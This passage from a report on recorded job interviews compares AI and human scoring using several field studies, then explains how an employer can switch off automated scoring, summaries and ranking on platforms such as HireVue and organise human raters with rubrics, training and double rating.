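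Jobindex doesn't know whom its clients hired, so the study has no measure of the quality of hires. The closest measure is candidates' replies, which indicate interest in the job but not ability to do it. About 15% of the people contacted responded positively, and recruiters with more equal lists got no fewer positive replies. This suggests that contacting more women didn't mean contacting people who were less interested in the job.

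### Two shortlists from the same recordings

The Monash University experiment by Avery and colleagues is closer to the choice an employer faces with recorded interviews. The AI and professional recruiters independently marked the same 1,019 submissions, and the recruiters didn't know that an AI was involved. The researchers could therefore compare the shortlist based on the AI's scores with the one based on the recruiters' marks.

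The shortlists were quite different. The correlation between the two sets of marks was 0.43. The table gives the share of men and of applicants from racial groups underrepresented in the technology industry, mostly Black and Hispanic Americans.

| Group | All who were marked | Recruiters' top 25% | AI's top 25% | AI's top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 58.8% | 62.9% | 48.1% | 42.2% |
| Underrepresented racial groups | 32.4% | 30.3% | 37.4% | 42.0% |

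If this employer switched from the score to the recruiters' marks, it would shortlist more men and fewer people from underrepresented groups. Human choices were less favorable to women than the AI's here, but more favorable at Jobindex. An employer can't assume that human review will be more or less fair than its software without comparing the two on its own applicants.

The AI's shortlists were more diverse, as Avery and colleagues report, but a diverse shortlist can still have unequal selection rates. On the recruiters' shortlist, women's selection rate was about 0.84 of men's. Men's rate was about 0.65 of women's in the AI's top quarter and about 0.51 in its top tenth, both well below the 0.8 warning level. The women may have given better answers. Part of the gap also seems to reflect differences in background, because the AI's preference for women fell by about half when the researchers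 adjusted for applicants' characteristics. The AI's score predicted later employment about equally well for men and women, but it could still have been too high overall for one group.

The table leaves out the recruiters' top 10% because their marks clustered so closely that the top quarter and the top tenth had the same cutoff. An employer that switches scoring off and needs a small shortlist may find that its reviewers have given many candidates the same mark.

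### Applicants who left before anyone assessed them

Avery and colleagues tested whether applicants were more likely to complete a recorded interview if they expected people, rather than an AI, to assess it. They told some applicants that an AI would assess their recording and others that the hiring team would. Completion was about 3 percentage points lower among those told to expect AI assessment, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

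The recording itself put off far more people. Of applicants asked only to click a link to confirm their interest, 85% did. Of 94 people invited to a live online interview, 68% took part, while only 40% of those invited to a recorded interview completed it. Well-qualified people were also lost. Among applicants with a degree, 87% of those asked only to click the link did so, compared with 41% of those asked to complete a recorded interview. Women were about 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, although men and women clicked the link at similar rates.

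In a separate survey, Avery and colleagues showed 606 people with suitable skills one of the two invitations. Those shown the recorded-interview invitation rated the process less fair (6.6 out of 10) than those shown the live-interview invitation (7.8). They also thought the employer had invited a larger share of applicants, so they expected more competition. An employer that keeps the recordings and switches off only the score would leave both concerns largely in place, and human review can't help applicants who have already dropped out.

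### What the employer may lose with the score

Fairness is only one reason to use a score. If the score helps predict who will do well, an employer that stops using it may choose worse candidates.

Avery and colleagues used LinkedIn to follow up roughly 80% of the people assessed. The table shows how much more likely each outcome was for someone whose mark was one standard deviation higher, roughly the difference between an average applicant and one at the 84th percentile.

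| Outcome | AI score | Recruiters' score |
|---|---|---|
| Had a new job or role | +7.2 percentage points | +3.9 |
| Had found work, if previously unemployed | +7.9 | +1.2 |
| Held a senior position | +6.1 | −1.2 |

About 44% of applicants had a new job or role. A high AI score was associated with a chance of about 51%, and a high recruiter score with about 48%. When the researchers used both scores together, a high AI score still added 6.8 percentage points but a high recruiter score added only 0.9, so the recruiters' scores barely improved the prediction of this outcome once the AI's were known.

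That finding counts against the expectation that reviewers will notice valuable qualities the software has missed. One reason may be that the recruiters anchored on the first answer. When Avery and colleagues added the marks for the five questions to their prediction one at a time, each of the AI's marks improved it, but the recruiters' marks after the first hardly helped. The recruiters' marks also became less predictive as the day went on.

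Switching off the AI score still loses little information. The score accounted for only 2% of the variation in who got a new job or role. Its advantage over the recruiters' marks in predicting this outcome and who found work was only weakly significant. The result for seniority was clearer, but the researchers hadn't registered it in advance. Most submissions also had marks from just one recruiter, and averaging several recruiters' marks might have narrowed the gap.

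The recruiters in this study never saw the score, so the study doesn't show what they would have done with it. An older study of hiring tests provides more evidence on that question.

### Managers who overrode a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test asked about technical and cognitive skills, personality and how applicants would handle situations at work. An algorithm then rated each applicant green, yellow or red. The firms showed hiring managers the rating and encouraged them to use it, but let them hire whomever they liked. This was score-assisted review, but the score came from a questionnaire rather than a recorded interview.

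The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare people hired with and without it. People hired with the test stayed substantially longer. This matters in these jobs because the median worker left after 99 days and spent the first several weeks in paid training. Among workers who had left, those rated green stayed 12 days longer on average than those rated yellow, who stayed 18 days longer than those rated red.

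Hoffman and colleagues then asked whether managers hired better workers by overriding the test. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant while another with a higher rating went unhired. A manager might have a good reason to do this, such as a yellow applicant being impressive in an interview and a green one being rude. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something like this, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better workers.

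Managers who overrode the test more often ended up with workers who left sooner, even when Hoffman and colleagues compared managers with similar pools of applicants. The researchers infer that managers often overrode the test because they were biased or mistaken. They also checked whether managers were accepting shorter stays to get faster workers, and found no sign of this in output per hour, which they had for about a quarter of hires.

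The study was observational, and Hoffman and colleagues couldn't see job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would look like one who had ignored the test. Another manager's green applicants might have been unusually weak in ways the data didn't capture. The researchers tried to account for both problems but couldn't rule them out completely.

The result is also an average, so managers may have made some excellent exceptions and a larger number of bad ones. An employer could respond by limiting overrides, or by requiring reasons for them and checking how those hires turn out. Removing the test would be strange, since the study suggests that it was useful and that managers often went wrong by departing from it. But employers can't assume that this holds for a recorded-interview score. These firms had a test designed to predict performance in one simple job, and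 they could check it against how long workers stayed, whereas most interview scores predict raters' marks.

### AI interviews with people making the decisions

An employer can also use AI to collect information and leave the judging to people. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) tested this in a field experiment with about 70,000 applicants. They were applying for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines through PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). The researchers randomly assigned applicants to a live interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The main comparison covers the 53,660 applicants who were not offered a choice, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems.

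Human recruiters then evaluated every applicant's interview and standardised test result and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. The 2025 abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), also reports 18% more job starts and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse.

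These percentages count all applicants, including those who got no offer. Because starts and 30-day retention rose by almost the same amount, people who started after an AI interview were about as likely to stay for a month as those who started after a human one. The firm found a larger number of suitable people, but the individual hires weren't noticeably better. Jabarian and Henkel also found no fall in the hired workers' productivity.

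They attribute the gain to consistency. In the transcripts, the AI covered the topics more consistently than human interviewers did, while still responding to what each applicant said, and it collected more information relevant to hiring. This benefit is separate from accurate scoring, and a recorded-interview platform keeps part of it when scoring is off because every applicant still gets the same questions. But recorded interviews don't allow follow-up questions. An AI voice agent could have asked Farida how her rebuilt study turned out, while a reviewer watching her recording would have to judge her without knowing.

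In the experiment, the AI outperformed people at conducting interviews, but nobody tested it against them at judging the answers. The results therefore don't support automated scoring, although headlines about AI outperforming recruiters might suggest otherwise.

### How much time review takes

eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as the human-led ones. But the firm saved the time its recruiters would have spent interviewing. The ratio of review times isn't enough to show whether the firm saved staff time overall, because that depends on how long the interviews and reviews lasted. Technical faults also disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews.

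The Monash experiment gives a better idea of how much work it takes to rate every submission. Each of the four recruiters marked about 250 submissions over 15 days, or about 17 a day. If every applicant had used the full ten minutes, each recruiter would have spent just under three hours a day listening or watching, plus time for marking. At the same pace, four reviewers at Farida's bank could rate all 1,000 submissions in about three working weeks. That seems manageable for a graduate scheme that recruits once a year, but it would be much harder for an employer with 50,000 applicants.

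Time may also affect fairness. Recruiters at Jobindex get instructions to spend less time on each vacancy during busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers think this may explain why the ratio of women to men varied so much from month to month. They didn't test this directly. If they are right, an employer that promises human review but gives reviewers too little time could see a smaller improvement in fairness than it hoped for.

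### Recruiters who feel in control

The studies so far measure what recruiters did. In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters between September and December 2025. They asked how much control the recruiters thought they had when using generative AI, which includes tools such as ChatGPT that write and summarise text.

The recruiters overwhelmingly felt that they alone made the hiring decisions, but some described doing little to check the AI's choices. One used an AI agent that approved about 15% of applicants for interview, and said she could move them forward "almost blindly". She still felt in control, because she was responsible for the result and the bot did only what she told it. Another saw no need to double-check which applicants her screening tool had filtered out. A recruiter who doesn't check those rejections is formally responsible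 for the decision but cannot notice a good applicant the tool has rejected.

Recruiters also used AI for tasks that didn't look like decisions but influenced them. They used it to write job descriptions, interview questions and rubrics, and to summarise what candidates had said. One recruiter added AI summaries of his interviews to the file for the hiring manager, and said that people very rarely went back to the transcript. If a summary leaves out the best part of an answer, the manager will judge the candidate without it, and may honestly say that AI wasn't involved.

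Surati and colleagues found little agreement among recruiters about whether AI saved time. One claimed that it saved 60% of the day. Others described writing long prompts, redoing poor results, and receiving a flood of applications written with AI. One said she knew of no company that had greatly increased its placements because of AI. Some recruiters had responded to polished applications by relying more on instinct and cultural fit, which could easily bring in the biases they hoped AI would remove.

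Several also worried about losing skills. A recruiter with a year's experience was trying to rely less on ChatGPT in case she lost access to it. When employers switch off AI after several years, some of their reviewers may have had little practice assessing people without it.

The accounts come from a small group who all used generative AI, and only 19 of the 560 people the researchers first approached took part. The study can't show how common these habits are or whether any candidate lost a job because of them. It also covers AI throughout recruitment, and recorded-interview scores are only a small part of that. But the gap between feeling in control and being in control fits the experiments by Wilson and colleagues and the Joint Research Centre, in which people judged poorly how much advice had influenced them.

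One director of recruitment said his team had used an AI-written rubric without checking it properly. The seventh item didn't belong there, and the interviewers hadn't asked candidates about it. The team noticed only when they filled in the rubric, and the mistake affected how they ranked the candidates. People had conducted the interviews and given the marks, so switching off automated scoring would not have prevented this.

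## Switching off the automated features

After an employer switches off automated scoring, a recorded-interview platform may still sort applicants, summarise their answers or move some of them to the next stage. These features often have their own settings, so an employer that wants people to assess every submission has to list the automated features, decide which to disable, change the settings and test them. It can then tell applicants accurately how it will assess them.

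### What reviewers see with each feature on and off

HireVue's help pages, for example, describe a list in which each applicant appears as a card, and a separate page where reviewers watch the answers. When scoring is on, the card shows the software's score, and the review page gives an overall score and one for each competency, according to *AI scored ranked recommendations*. *Review page (on-demand interviews)* explains that reviewers see the questions, a link to each recorded answer, and tools for entering their own ratings and comments when scoring is off.

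The table covers the main features. The row on misconduct flags is based on Crosschq, another interview platform, which lets customers switch its "Fraud Analysis" tab on or off. An applicant-tracking system is the database where an employer stores applications and records their progress.

| Feature | With it on, the reviewer sees | With it off, the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | An overall score and a score for each competency | The questions, the recordings and a form for their own ratings |
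| Ranking and default order | Applicants without a score first, then the others from highest score to lowest | A list in some other order, such as by name or completion date |
| Filters and cut-offs | Sometimes only the applicants above a chosen score, some of whom the platform may already have advanced | Every applicant, with nobody advanced until a person decides |
| Summaries | A short AI-written account of the answers | No account of the answers unless a colleague writes one |
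| Transcripts | Searchable text alongside the recording | The recording alone |
| Misconduct flags | A warning or report about suspected cheating | No automated warning |
| Scores passed to the applicant-tracking system | A result in the applicant's record, sometimes before anyone has watched the recording | A link to the recording, and later the reviewers' ratings |

HireVue lists applicants without a score first by default because someone has to review them manually. On the older "classic" version of its platform, the overall score is a ranking, so a score of 75% means the applicant did better than 75% of the others. An applicant who scores 50% may have given good answers but competed against strong applicants. HireVue recommends reviewing the top tier first, then the middle, then the bottom.

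HireVue sells an add-on called Interview Insights that summarises recorded answers. In a December 2025 list of its AI features, HireVue says the add-on uses Claude Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. If the questions come from HireVue's own library, the add-on also identifies behaviours from the rubric that the applicant has shown. An employer could therefore switch off the score and still have software doing part of the reviewer's job.

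A reviewer who sees no score on the interview platform may still find one in the applicant-tracking system. HireVue can send assessment and interview results to some of these systems. According to its *General FAQs on ATS Integrations*, the assessment company Criteria can send test results before anyone has evaluated the recordings, so that customers can start shortlisting early.

Some automated scores don't involve AI. HireVue's Virtual Job Tryouts, which simulate parts of a job, use scoring formulas designed by psychologists. Employers can also assign points to multiple-choice answers and set a minimum total. So an employer could truthfully say it had switched off AI scoring while still using software to score applicants.

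### Deciding what to disable

If people are going to rate every submission without an automated score, the employer has to disable the score and any ranking, filter or cut-off based on it. It should also disable AI summaries, since reviewers who are supposed to watch every interview don't need help choosing which ones to watch. Spark Hire, another recorded-interview platform, puts a summary below each video and describes it as a quick way to make that choice.

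The case for keeping transcripts is stronger. A deaf reviewer may need one, and any reviewer can use one to check what an applicant said. But the employer should know who produces them. According to HireVue's 2025 list, the company also transcribes unscored recordings, using Google's service. For scored interviews, it runs Rev.ai's software on its own servers. Switching off scoring may therefore send applicants' audio to an outside company, though HireVue says none of its outside providers keeps the data to train models. HireVue's 2026 guide mentions Google only in connection with Interview Insights, so an employer without that add-on should ask whether HireVue still transcribes its recordings.

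Misconduct flags can count against an applicant even though they aren't scores. Washington State University's *The Rise of AI in the Recruitment Process* advises against using AI-detection tools in hiring because they often mistake human writing for AI writing and miss text that AI wrote. This advice concerns CVs, cover letters and writing samples, so it applies to spoken answers only by analogy. An employer that wants to keep the flags could send them to someone who isn't rating the applicant and have that person watch the recording before taking any action.

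One recruiter may not have the authority or system access to make all these changes. The University of Illinois System's *AI Guidelines for Hiring and Employment* tells departments to consult their human-resources, equity and IT offices about using AI in employment. IT staff are particularly useful because some of the settings may be in the applicant-tracking system.

### Institutions that have people review the recordings

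The University of Colorado Boulder uses HireVue mainly to hire staff, often as the first step before a live interview. In a 2024 page for applicants, *What is HireVue and How Does it Help us to Hire You?*, the university says that members of the hiring team review every recording and that it does not use "AI or other automated systems" to evaluate them. That statement also covers automated scoring that doesn't use AI.

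The university says it uses recorded interviews because they make hiring more equitable and let its teams learn about more candidates than they could with traditional interviews. It doesn't explain why it avoids automated evaluation, but it tells applicants that reviewers are listening to what they say and not judging their appearance or background.

St. Jude Children's Research Hospital uses HireVue without the AI features for some jobs, and recruiters and hiring managers review the recordings. The hospital gives more direct reasons in *Our Transparency in Hiring* (current in August 2026), saying that automated processes may not fully capture an applicant's skills, experience and potential. It also connects human review with fairness and with treating each applicant as an individual.

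Reviewers may not notice more than software does. In the Monash experiment, the recruiters' marks added little to what the AI's scores already predicted. But an employer can still value individual attention for its own sake.

The largest example in education is the Video Interview Tool for Admissions (VITA), which the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) introduced in 2020 so that medical schools could interview applicants safely during the pandemic. Applicants recorded six answers on HireVue. In a July 2020 document for medical schools, AAMC (2020) says that the "AAMC and HireVue will not score video responses." It also says that the platform "does not use AI technology to score" them.

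Each medical school evaluated the recordings using its own system. The AAMC gave schools a sample rubric and required their admissions committees to take training on unconscious bias. It also recommended that schools enter ratings in their own systems rather than in HireVue, so that the ratings would be easier to combine with the rest of the application. The AAMC's statements rule out automated scoring, but the AAMC didn't say whether HireVue transcribed the answers.

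According to the American Medical Association, 45 medical schools used VITA in the 2021 admissions cycle. It seems to have lasted only that one cycle. An applicant wrote in *2021-2022 Wake Forest*, a Student Doctor Network forum discussion, that the AAMC had said it was not offering VITA that year. This evidence is second-hand, but it fits the AAMC's description of VITA as a response to the pandemic. The AAMC says in *From Face-to-Face to FaceTime* that it launched the tool to supplement that year's alternatives to in-person interviews.

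VITA is easy to confuse with the Standardized Video Interview, an earlier AAMC programme for doctors applying for residency training. The AAMC based VITA on that programme, but the earlier one gave applicants scores. AMA's *Fade to black* reports that the AAMC scrapped the Standardized Video Interview. That decision doesn't show how well VITA worked, and neither does VITA's short life, since the emergency that prompted it had eased.

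Other organisations describe similar practices in less detail. Atlanta's school district said it relied on 50 human recruiters to score its HireVue recordings (Fortune, 2021). The US Office of Personnel Management instructs panels of raters to agree on final ratings through its interview system, but these instructions aren't a policy on AI. The College Board, which runs the American SAT admissions test, tells job applicants that people review their applications and make the hiring decisions, and that it uses BrightHire software to record and transcribe interviews.

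### Changing the settings

The simplest way to avoid automated scoring on HireVue is not to license it. HireVue's *AI scored comparison* describes two versions of the feature, "recommendations" and "ranked recommendations", both of which require a licence. An employer that licenses scoring for some vacancies needs to make sure it is not used for the others.

HireVue attaches an assessment to the recorded interview if a recruiter builds the vacancy from a job template with an AI-scored question set. To check for one, the recruiter can open the job summary and look for an "Assessment" link in the interview settings. Recruiters can't change the assessment's options there, so it is safer to build the vacancy from a template without AI-scored questions. HireVue's Assessment Builder also lets users choose whether to include AI scoring.

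HireVue can hide a score from recruiters while still calculating it. Its *Assessments* explains that a customer's licence can show or hide a Virtual Job Tryout score. When the score is hidden, recruiters can't see it on an applicant's card or filter by it. HireVue doesn't specify whether a hidden score can still advance an applicant automatically, so the employer should ask.

Automatic advancement has two settings, one for the assessment and one for the next stage. The employer should choose manual advancement for the next stage, which also avoids a problem with human ratings. HireVue's *Advancement* warns that if an employer uses reviewers' ratings to advance applicants automatically, the platform counts only the first rating submitted. Suppose the bank sets a minimum of four stars. If Farida's first reviewer gives her three stars and the second gives her five, the platform won't advance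 her, although a recruiter still can manually.

The applicant-tracking system may have its own cut-off. Workday, which makes widely used human-resources software, lets employers write rules that continue or end an application based on test results. An employer that switches off automatic advancement on HireVue should also check for such rules and hide any test results from reviewers.

Reviewers can also see scores from earlier applications. By default, HireVue gives hiring managers links to an applicant's previous interviews and assessments. If Farida applied for another job at the bank last year and got an automated score, her new reviewer might find it through those links. An administrator can turn off access to these earlier submissions.

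The employer should make all these changes before inviting applicants, because HireVue's *Edit or remove stages* advises against editing a stage's settings once invitations have gone out. On other platforms, too, a late change may mean that applicants are treated differently. Spark Hire has one account-wide switch for AI reviews, and changing it affects newly submitted interviews. If an employer turned it off halfway through a vacancy, earlier applicants would probably still have their AI ratings.

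### When only one applicant opts out

An applicant who refuses AI evaluation still answers the same questions, and a recruiter rates the answers on the same rubric. Nothing changes for the other applicants. If 4% of the bank's 1,000 applicants refused, 40 would have no automated score and up to 960 would have one.

The bank would then have to compare two kinds of score. Suppose Farida opts out and her reviewer gives her a 3, while the software gives another applicant 3.4. The other applicant's answers may have been better, or Farida's reviewer may have been stricter than the software. Using the same rubric helps, but it doesn't guarantee that a person and the software will use the scale the same way. If the bank also sets a cut-off for automated scores, Farida has no score to meet it, so she may not advance unless someone remembers to move her forward manually.

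Farida's card would appear near the top of the default list, along with those of other applicants HireVue hadn't scored. The "unable to score" label can also mean that an answer was too short or that HireVue expected the transcript to be less than 70% accurate. A reviewer who sees only the label could mistakenly assume there was a problem with her answers.

If the bank switches off scoring for the whole vacancy, people rate all 1,000 applicants, and no applicant has to decide whether to refuse AI scoring. An individual opt-out helps an applicant who objects to AI scoring, but it doesn't let the employer assess everyone the same way.

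### Testing the settings and telling applicants

An employer can test its settings by having staff apply for the vacancy before it opens. Hirevire's *Using AI Scorecards to Evaluate Candidates*, a help page from another interview platform, recommends a test application to check that automated scoring works. Test applications can also show whether scoring is off, but they need more care for this purpose, because a platform may fail to score an applicant for reasons unrelated to the settings.

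Staff who pose as applicants to test whether scoring is off should give clear, full-length answers, because a ten-second mumble might get no score even with scoring on. If a page asks them to consent to AI evaluation, the employer already has a problem, since HireVue shows that page for interviews with AI-scored questions. They should still consent and check whether a score appears, because refusing would prevent a score and hide the mistake.

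Five dummy applicants are enough for a useful test of the ranking. The bank could ask them to give answers ranging from excellent to poor, and to submit in an order that matches neither the quality of their answers nor the alphabetical order of their names. If the platform then lists them from best to worst, it is probably still ranking them, because five people would fall into that order by chance once in 120 times.

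The bank should check the results in both a recruiter's account and a hiring manager's account, since each may have access to different information. It should look for scores, summaries and flags in the cards, filters, review pages and applicant-tracking system. It also needs to wait before checking whether anyone has advanced automatically, because HireVue lets customers delay automatic advancement.

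The bank can also check a data export, since HireVue's *Bulk Data Exports Field Definitions* lists a field that names the predictive model used to score interviews. If the export for the test vacancy names a model, scoring may still be on. If the bank has a scoring licence, it can also have the same staff give the same answers in a test vacancy with scoring turned on. Finding scores there and none in the real vacancy would be good evidence that the settings work. HireVue could still have calculated a score and stored it where the bank can't see it, so the bank should ask HireVue to confirm in writing that no such score exists.

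Once the settings pass the test, the employer can tell applicants what to expect. CU Boulder includes much of the information from its web page in the interview invitation, where applicants are more likely to see it. A notice for Farida's vacancy might read: "Members of our recruitment team will watch and rate every recording. We do not use software to score, rank or reject applicants. The platform produces a transcript, which reviewers can use to check what you said." This wording is more informative than "we do not use AI", which would be untrue if the platform used AI to transcribe her answers.

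The employer should also make sure that the platform doesn't contradict the notice. HireVue can send applicants a feedback report about their strengths based on an assessment. An applicant who had read that no software would score her might reasonably feel misled if she received one. The employer chooses whether to enable the report when it creates the interview stage.

### Contract terms that keep features off

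A successful test shows only how the platform works on that day. In 2025 Lever, which makes an applicant-tracking system, introduced AI interview transcripts and summaries that would be on by default. Customers had until October 10 to opt out by filling in a form, though administrators could still turn the feature off later. Lever's *AI Interview Transcripts and Summaries Lite* describes a setting that enables the feature only for newly created jobs. An employer with that setting could test an existing job, find no summaries, and then get them for the next job it creates. Spark Hire, by contrast, leaves its AI scores off until a customer enables them.

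In 2025, HireVue tested Interview Insights in the live systems of customers who joined a trial. HireVue warned in *Interview Insights Beta* (2025) that it might turn the features on before showing customers how they worked. Someone who joined such a trial to look at summaries for one vacancy could have exposed reviewers on another vacancy to the summaries.

HireVue says that it doesn't update models that affect applicants' scores without consulting the customer. That promise helps employers that use scoring, but it doesn't clearly cover a new summary or misconduct flag. An employer that wants these features off should name them in the contract. The contract should also bar the vendor from switching on any new feature that scores, ranks, summarises or flags applicants until a named person at the employer agrees in writing. Advance notice of updates, perhaps 30 days, would give the employer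 time to repeat the dummy test.

The contract should also cover recordings the platform has stored. HireVue keeps raw data so it can rescore interviews if something goes wrong, and its 2026 guide says it can use customers' data to train future scoring models. An employer that has promised applicants human review may want to prohibit the vendor from scoring the recordings later or using them for training. The contract could also require the vendor, if it scores an applicant by mistake, to tell the employer promptly, delete the score and provide a record of who saw it. The employer could then have the applicant rated again by someone who hadn't seen the score.

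## Having people rate every submission

When AI scoring is off, the result depends on how well an employer organises its reviewers. The AAMC's Standardized Video Interview (SVI), the forerunner of VITA, is an unusually well-documented case. Applicants for residency posts, mostly in emergency medicine, recorded answers to six questions. They had up to 30 seconds to read each question and three minutes to answer it, and trained people marked every answer. *Innovation in Residency Selection* (Bird, Hern and colleagues, 2019) reports on a 2016 research study of 855 applicants and on the first operational year, 2017, when 3,532 took part. The AAMC paid for the research, and two of the eight authors worked for it.

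### Questions and rubrics

Three of the SVI's questions tested communication and three tested knowledge of professional behaviour. One question asked applicants to describe a time when they had successfully communicated a difficult message. Twenty specialists from six fields of medicine checked each question for relevance and possible bias, and the AAMC kept only those that passed. Some questions were hypothetical, so that people who had never faced a situation could still say what they would do.

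Raters marked each answer from 1 (rudimentary) to 5 (exemplary). The rubric for each competency described every level and gave examples of behaviour, which the AAMC has kept secret to protect the test.

An employer can also write a rubric for each question. For Farida's question about a change of plan, a 2 might go to an answer that describes the change but no real response to it, a 4 to one that describes a well-chosen response, and a 5 to one that also gives the result. Her reviewer then knows that the missing ending rules out a 5 but not a 4. Without a rubric, one reviewer might ignore the omission and another might mark her down to 2.

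Bird and colleagues cite a 2014 review by Levashina and others, which found that structured interviews predict job performance adequately and produce smaller group differences than standardised tests. Most of that research concerns face-to-face interviews, and Bird and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the benefits apply to video interviews.

Interviewers can disagree widely when interviews are unstructured. Schnapp, Ritter and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Residency Applicants’ Communication and Professionalism*, asked doctors at the University of Wisconsin to interview 125 applicants in their usual style and rate the same two competencies from 1 to 25. The doctors' agreement was 0.26, where 1 is perfect. Chung, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *How Well Does the Standardized Video Interview Score Correlate with Traditional Interview*, looked at 34 applicants whom more than one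 programme had interviewed, and found almost no agreement (0.023). Part of this disagreement must come from applicants having a different conversation with each interviewer. Recording the answers removes that part even without a rubric, so using these figures as a baseline would overstate how much a rubric alone improves agreement.

### Training on sample answers

Two reviewers can read the same rubric and still differ in strictness, because one thinks a 4 means "good" and the other thinks it means "nearly perfect". Practice on shared examples should reduce the difference.

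The SVI's raters were human-resources professionals, so the AAMC first had to find out what doctors wanted. It asked the directors and teaching staff of emergency medicine programmes to watch actors give sample answers, discuss them and agree on a mark for each. The raters then learned from those answers, practised on others and got feedback. A bank could do the same with recordings from volunteers. These should include a fluent answer with little substance and a halting one with a good example, since reviewers are likely to disagree most about those.

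The AAMC increased the training from about four hours in 2016 to 16 hours in 2017, with more time on following a set process and on unconscious bias. Agreement at the end of training didn't improve, measuring 0.81 in the first year and 0.78 in the second.

### Who rates which answer, and when

Six different people marked each SVI applicant, one for each question, and the AAMC added up their marks to give a total from 6 to 30. A harsh rater could therefore affect only one of an applicant's six marks. This also prevents the anchoring on first answers seen in the Monash experiment, since a person who sees only Farida's third answer can't be influenced by her first.

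When a submission is split among raters, nobody hears everything the applicant said. If Farida mentions in her fourth answer how the rebuilt study turned out, the rater of her second answer won't know. Splitting still seems worthwhile when the rubric covers one competency at a time.

The AAMC also randomised the order in which raters saw the answers. An average answer may look poor after three excellent ones, and a tired reviewer may judge less well, as the Monash recruiters seem to have done late in the day. If everyone works through a list by date of submission, the same applicants may meet tired reviewers every time. If each reviewer gets a different random order, both of Farida's raters are unlikely to reach her at the end of the day. Reviewers will still get tired, so an employer should also limit how many hours they watch each day. Bird and colleagues report no comparison between random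 and fixed orders, so the SVI offers no evidence of how much randomising helped.

### What a second rater costs and adds

Suppose an employer gets 2,000 submissions, each with six three-minute answers:

2,000 × 6 × 3 minutes = 36,000 minutes = 600 hours

Having two people rate each submission would take 1,200 hours of viewing, or 60 hours for each of 20 reviewers. If entering a mark and a short reason takes a minute per answer, each reviewer needs another 20 hours, and training as long as the AAMC's adds 16, for a total of 96 hours each. At three hours of viewing a day, watching the recordings alone would take four working weeks.

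The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much reliability those hours buy. If one rater's marks have reliability *r*, the average of *k* raters' marks has reliability

*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With a single-rater reliability of 0.60, which means that 60% of the variation in marks reflects differences that other raters would also see, two raters give

(2 × 0.60) ÷ (1 + 0.60) = 1.20 ÷ 1.60 = 0.75

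| Raters per answer | Hours of viewing | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1,800 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 2,400 | 0.86 |

The second rater adds 0.15 and the fourth only 0.04, so most employers have little reason to use more than two. An employer that can't afford two for everyone could add a second rater only for applicants near the cut-off. If 600 of the 2,000 applicants were that close, the extra viewing would take 180 hours instead of 600. But an applicant whose first rater was much too harsh might score too far below the cut-off to get a second.

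The formula assumes that raters are equally good and make independent mistakes. Averaging can't correct an error that all the raters share, such as a dislike of roundabout storytelling.

The formula also helps interpret the SVI's published reliability of 0.81, a type of statistic that describes the average of several raters' marks, not one person's. It came from 2,160 ratings of 120 interviews, or three ratings for each of the six answers in an interview. If the 0.81 refers to the average of those three, a single rater's reliability was about 0.59. In live scoring each answer had one rater, so any single mark was probably a good deal less reliable than the published 0.81. The total of six marks would have been more reliable than any one of them, but with no second ratings the AAMC couldn't measure agreement on live answers.

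### Disagreements and reasons

Two raters are useful only if they work independently. Each should submit a mark before seeing the other's, because otherwise the first mark anchors the second, just as an automated score would.

The employer should also decide in advance what counts as a serious disagreement. If Farida's reviewers give her 4 and 3 for adaptability, the bank can average the marks. If they give her 4 and 2, one of them may have missed something, and an average of 3 would hide it. A third person who hasn't seen either mark could rate the answer, and the bank could use the middle mark. If this happened with one answer in ten, the employer with 2,000 submissions would need another 60 hours of viewing. A discussion between the two reviewers is quicker and may reveal what one of them missed, but a junior reviewer may defer to a senior one.

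Each mark should come with a short reason that refers to the answer and the rubric. For Farida, it might read, "Rebuilt the study from public records after losing access to participants. No result given." A reason such as "not very polished" would show the bank that the reviewer was marking delivery instead of adaptability. Written reasons also let a third rater or an auditor see how two people reached different marks. The SVI doesn't test this step or a third rating, and the case for both rests more on common sense than on experiments.

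### When reviewers run out of time

A reviewer who has fallen behind can play recordings at double speed, which would cut 600 hours to 300. Reading transcripts might take about 360 hours, assuming people speak at 150 words a minute and read at 250. Watching one answer in six would take 100 hours.

Some of these shortcuts are more harmful than others. Faster playback may not matter much for a clear speaker, though it could make an unfamiliar accent harder to follow. A transcript leaves out tone and may contain recognition errors, but it also hides the applicant's face and surroundings. An employer could reasonably decide that all reviewers will read transcripts. But if only some reviewers do so, and only for some applicants, the marks depend partly on how busy each reviewer was. Watching only one answer is worse because the reviewer misses most of the evidence.

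Busy reviewers left many SVI answers unwatched. Gallahue, Hiller and colleagues (2019), in *The AAMC Standardized Video Interview*, studied 175 emergency medicine programmes that could see applicants' scores and watch their recordings. According to the platform's logs, the median programme played 111 answers from 77 applicants, typically one of each applicant's six answers. Together, the programmes opened only half of the available answers. In a survey, 23 of the 33 programmes that watched none said they didn't have time.

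The AAMC's raters had already marked the recordings, so these programmes had less reason to watch them than a reviewer at Farida's bank. They could also use the raters' score instead. Steven Bird, who directed a residency programme and co-led the research, told AAMCNews in *A new video tool helps residency program directors screen applicants* that the SVI wasn't time-consuming because "most of the time, we relied simply on the score". People can rely on a score from human raters in the same way as an automated one.

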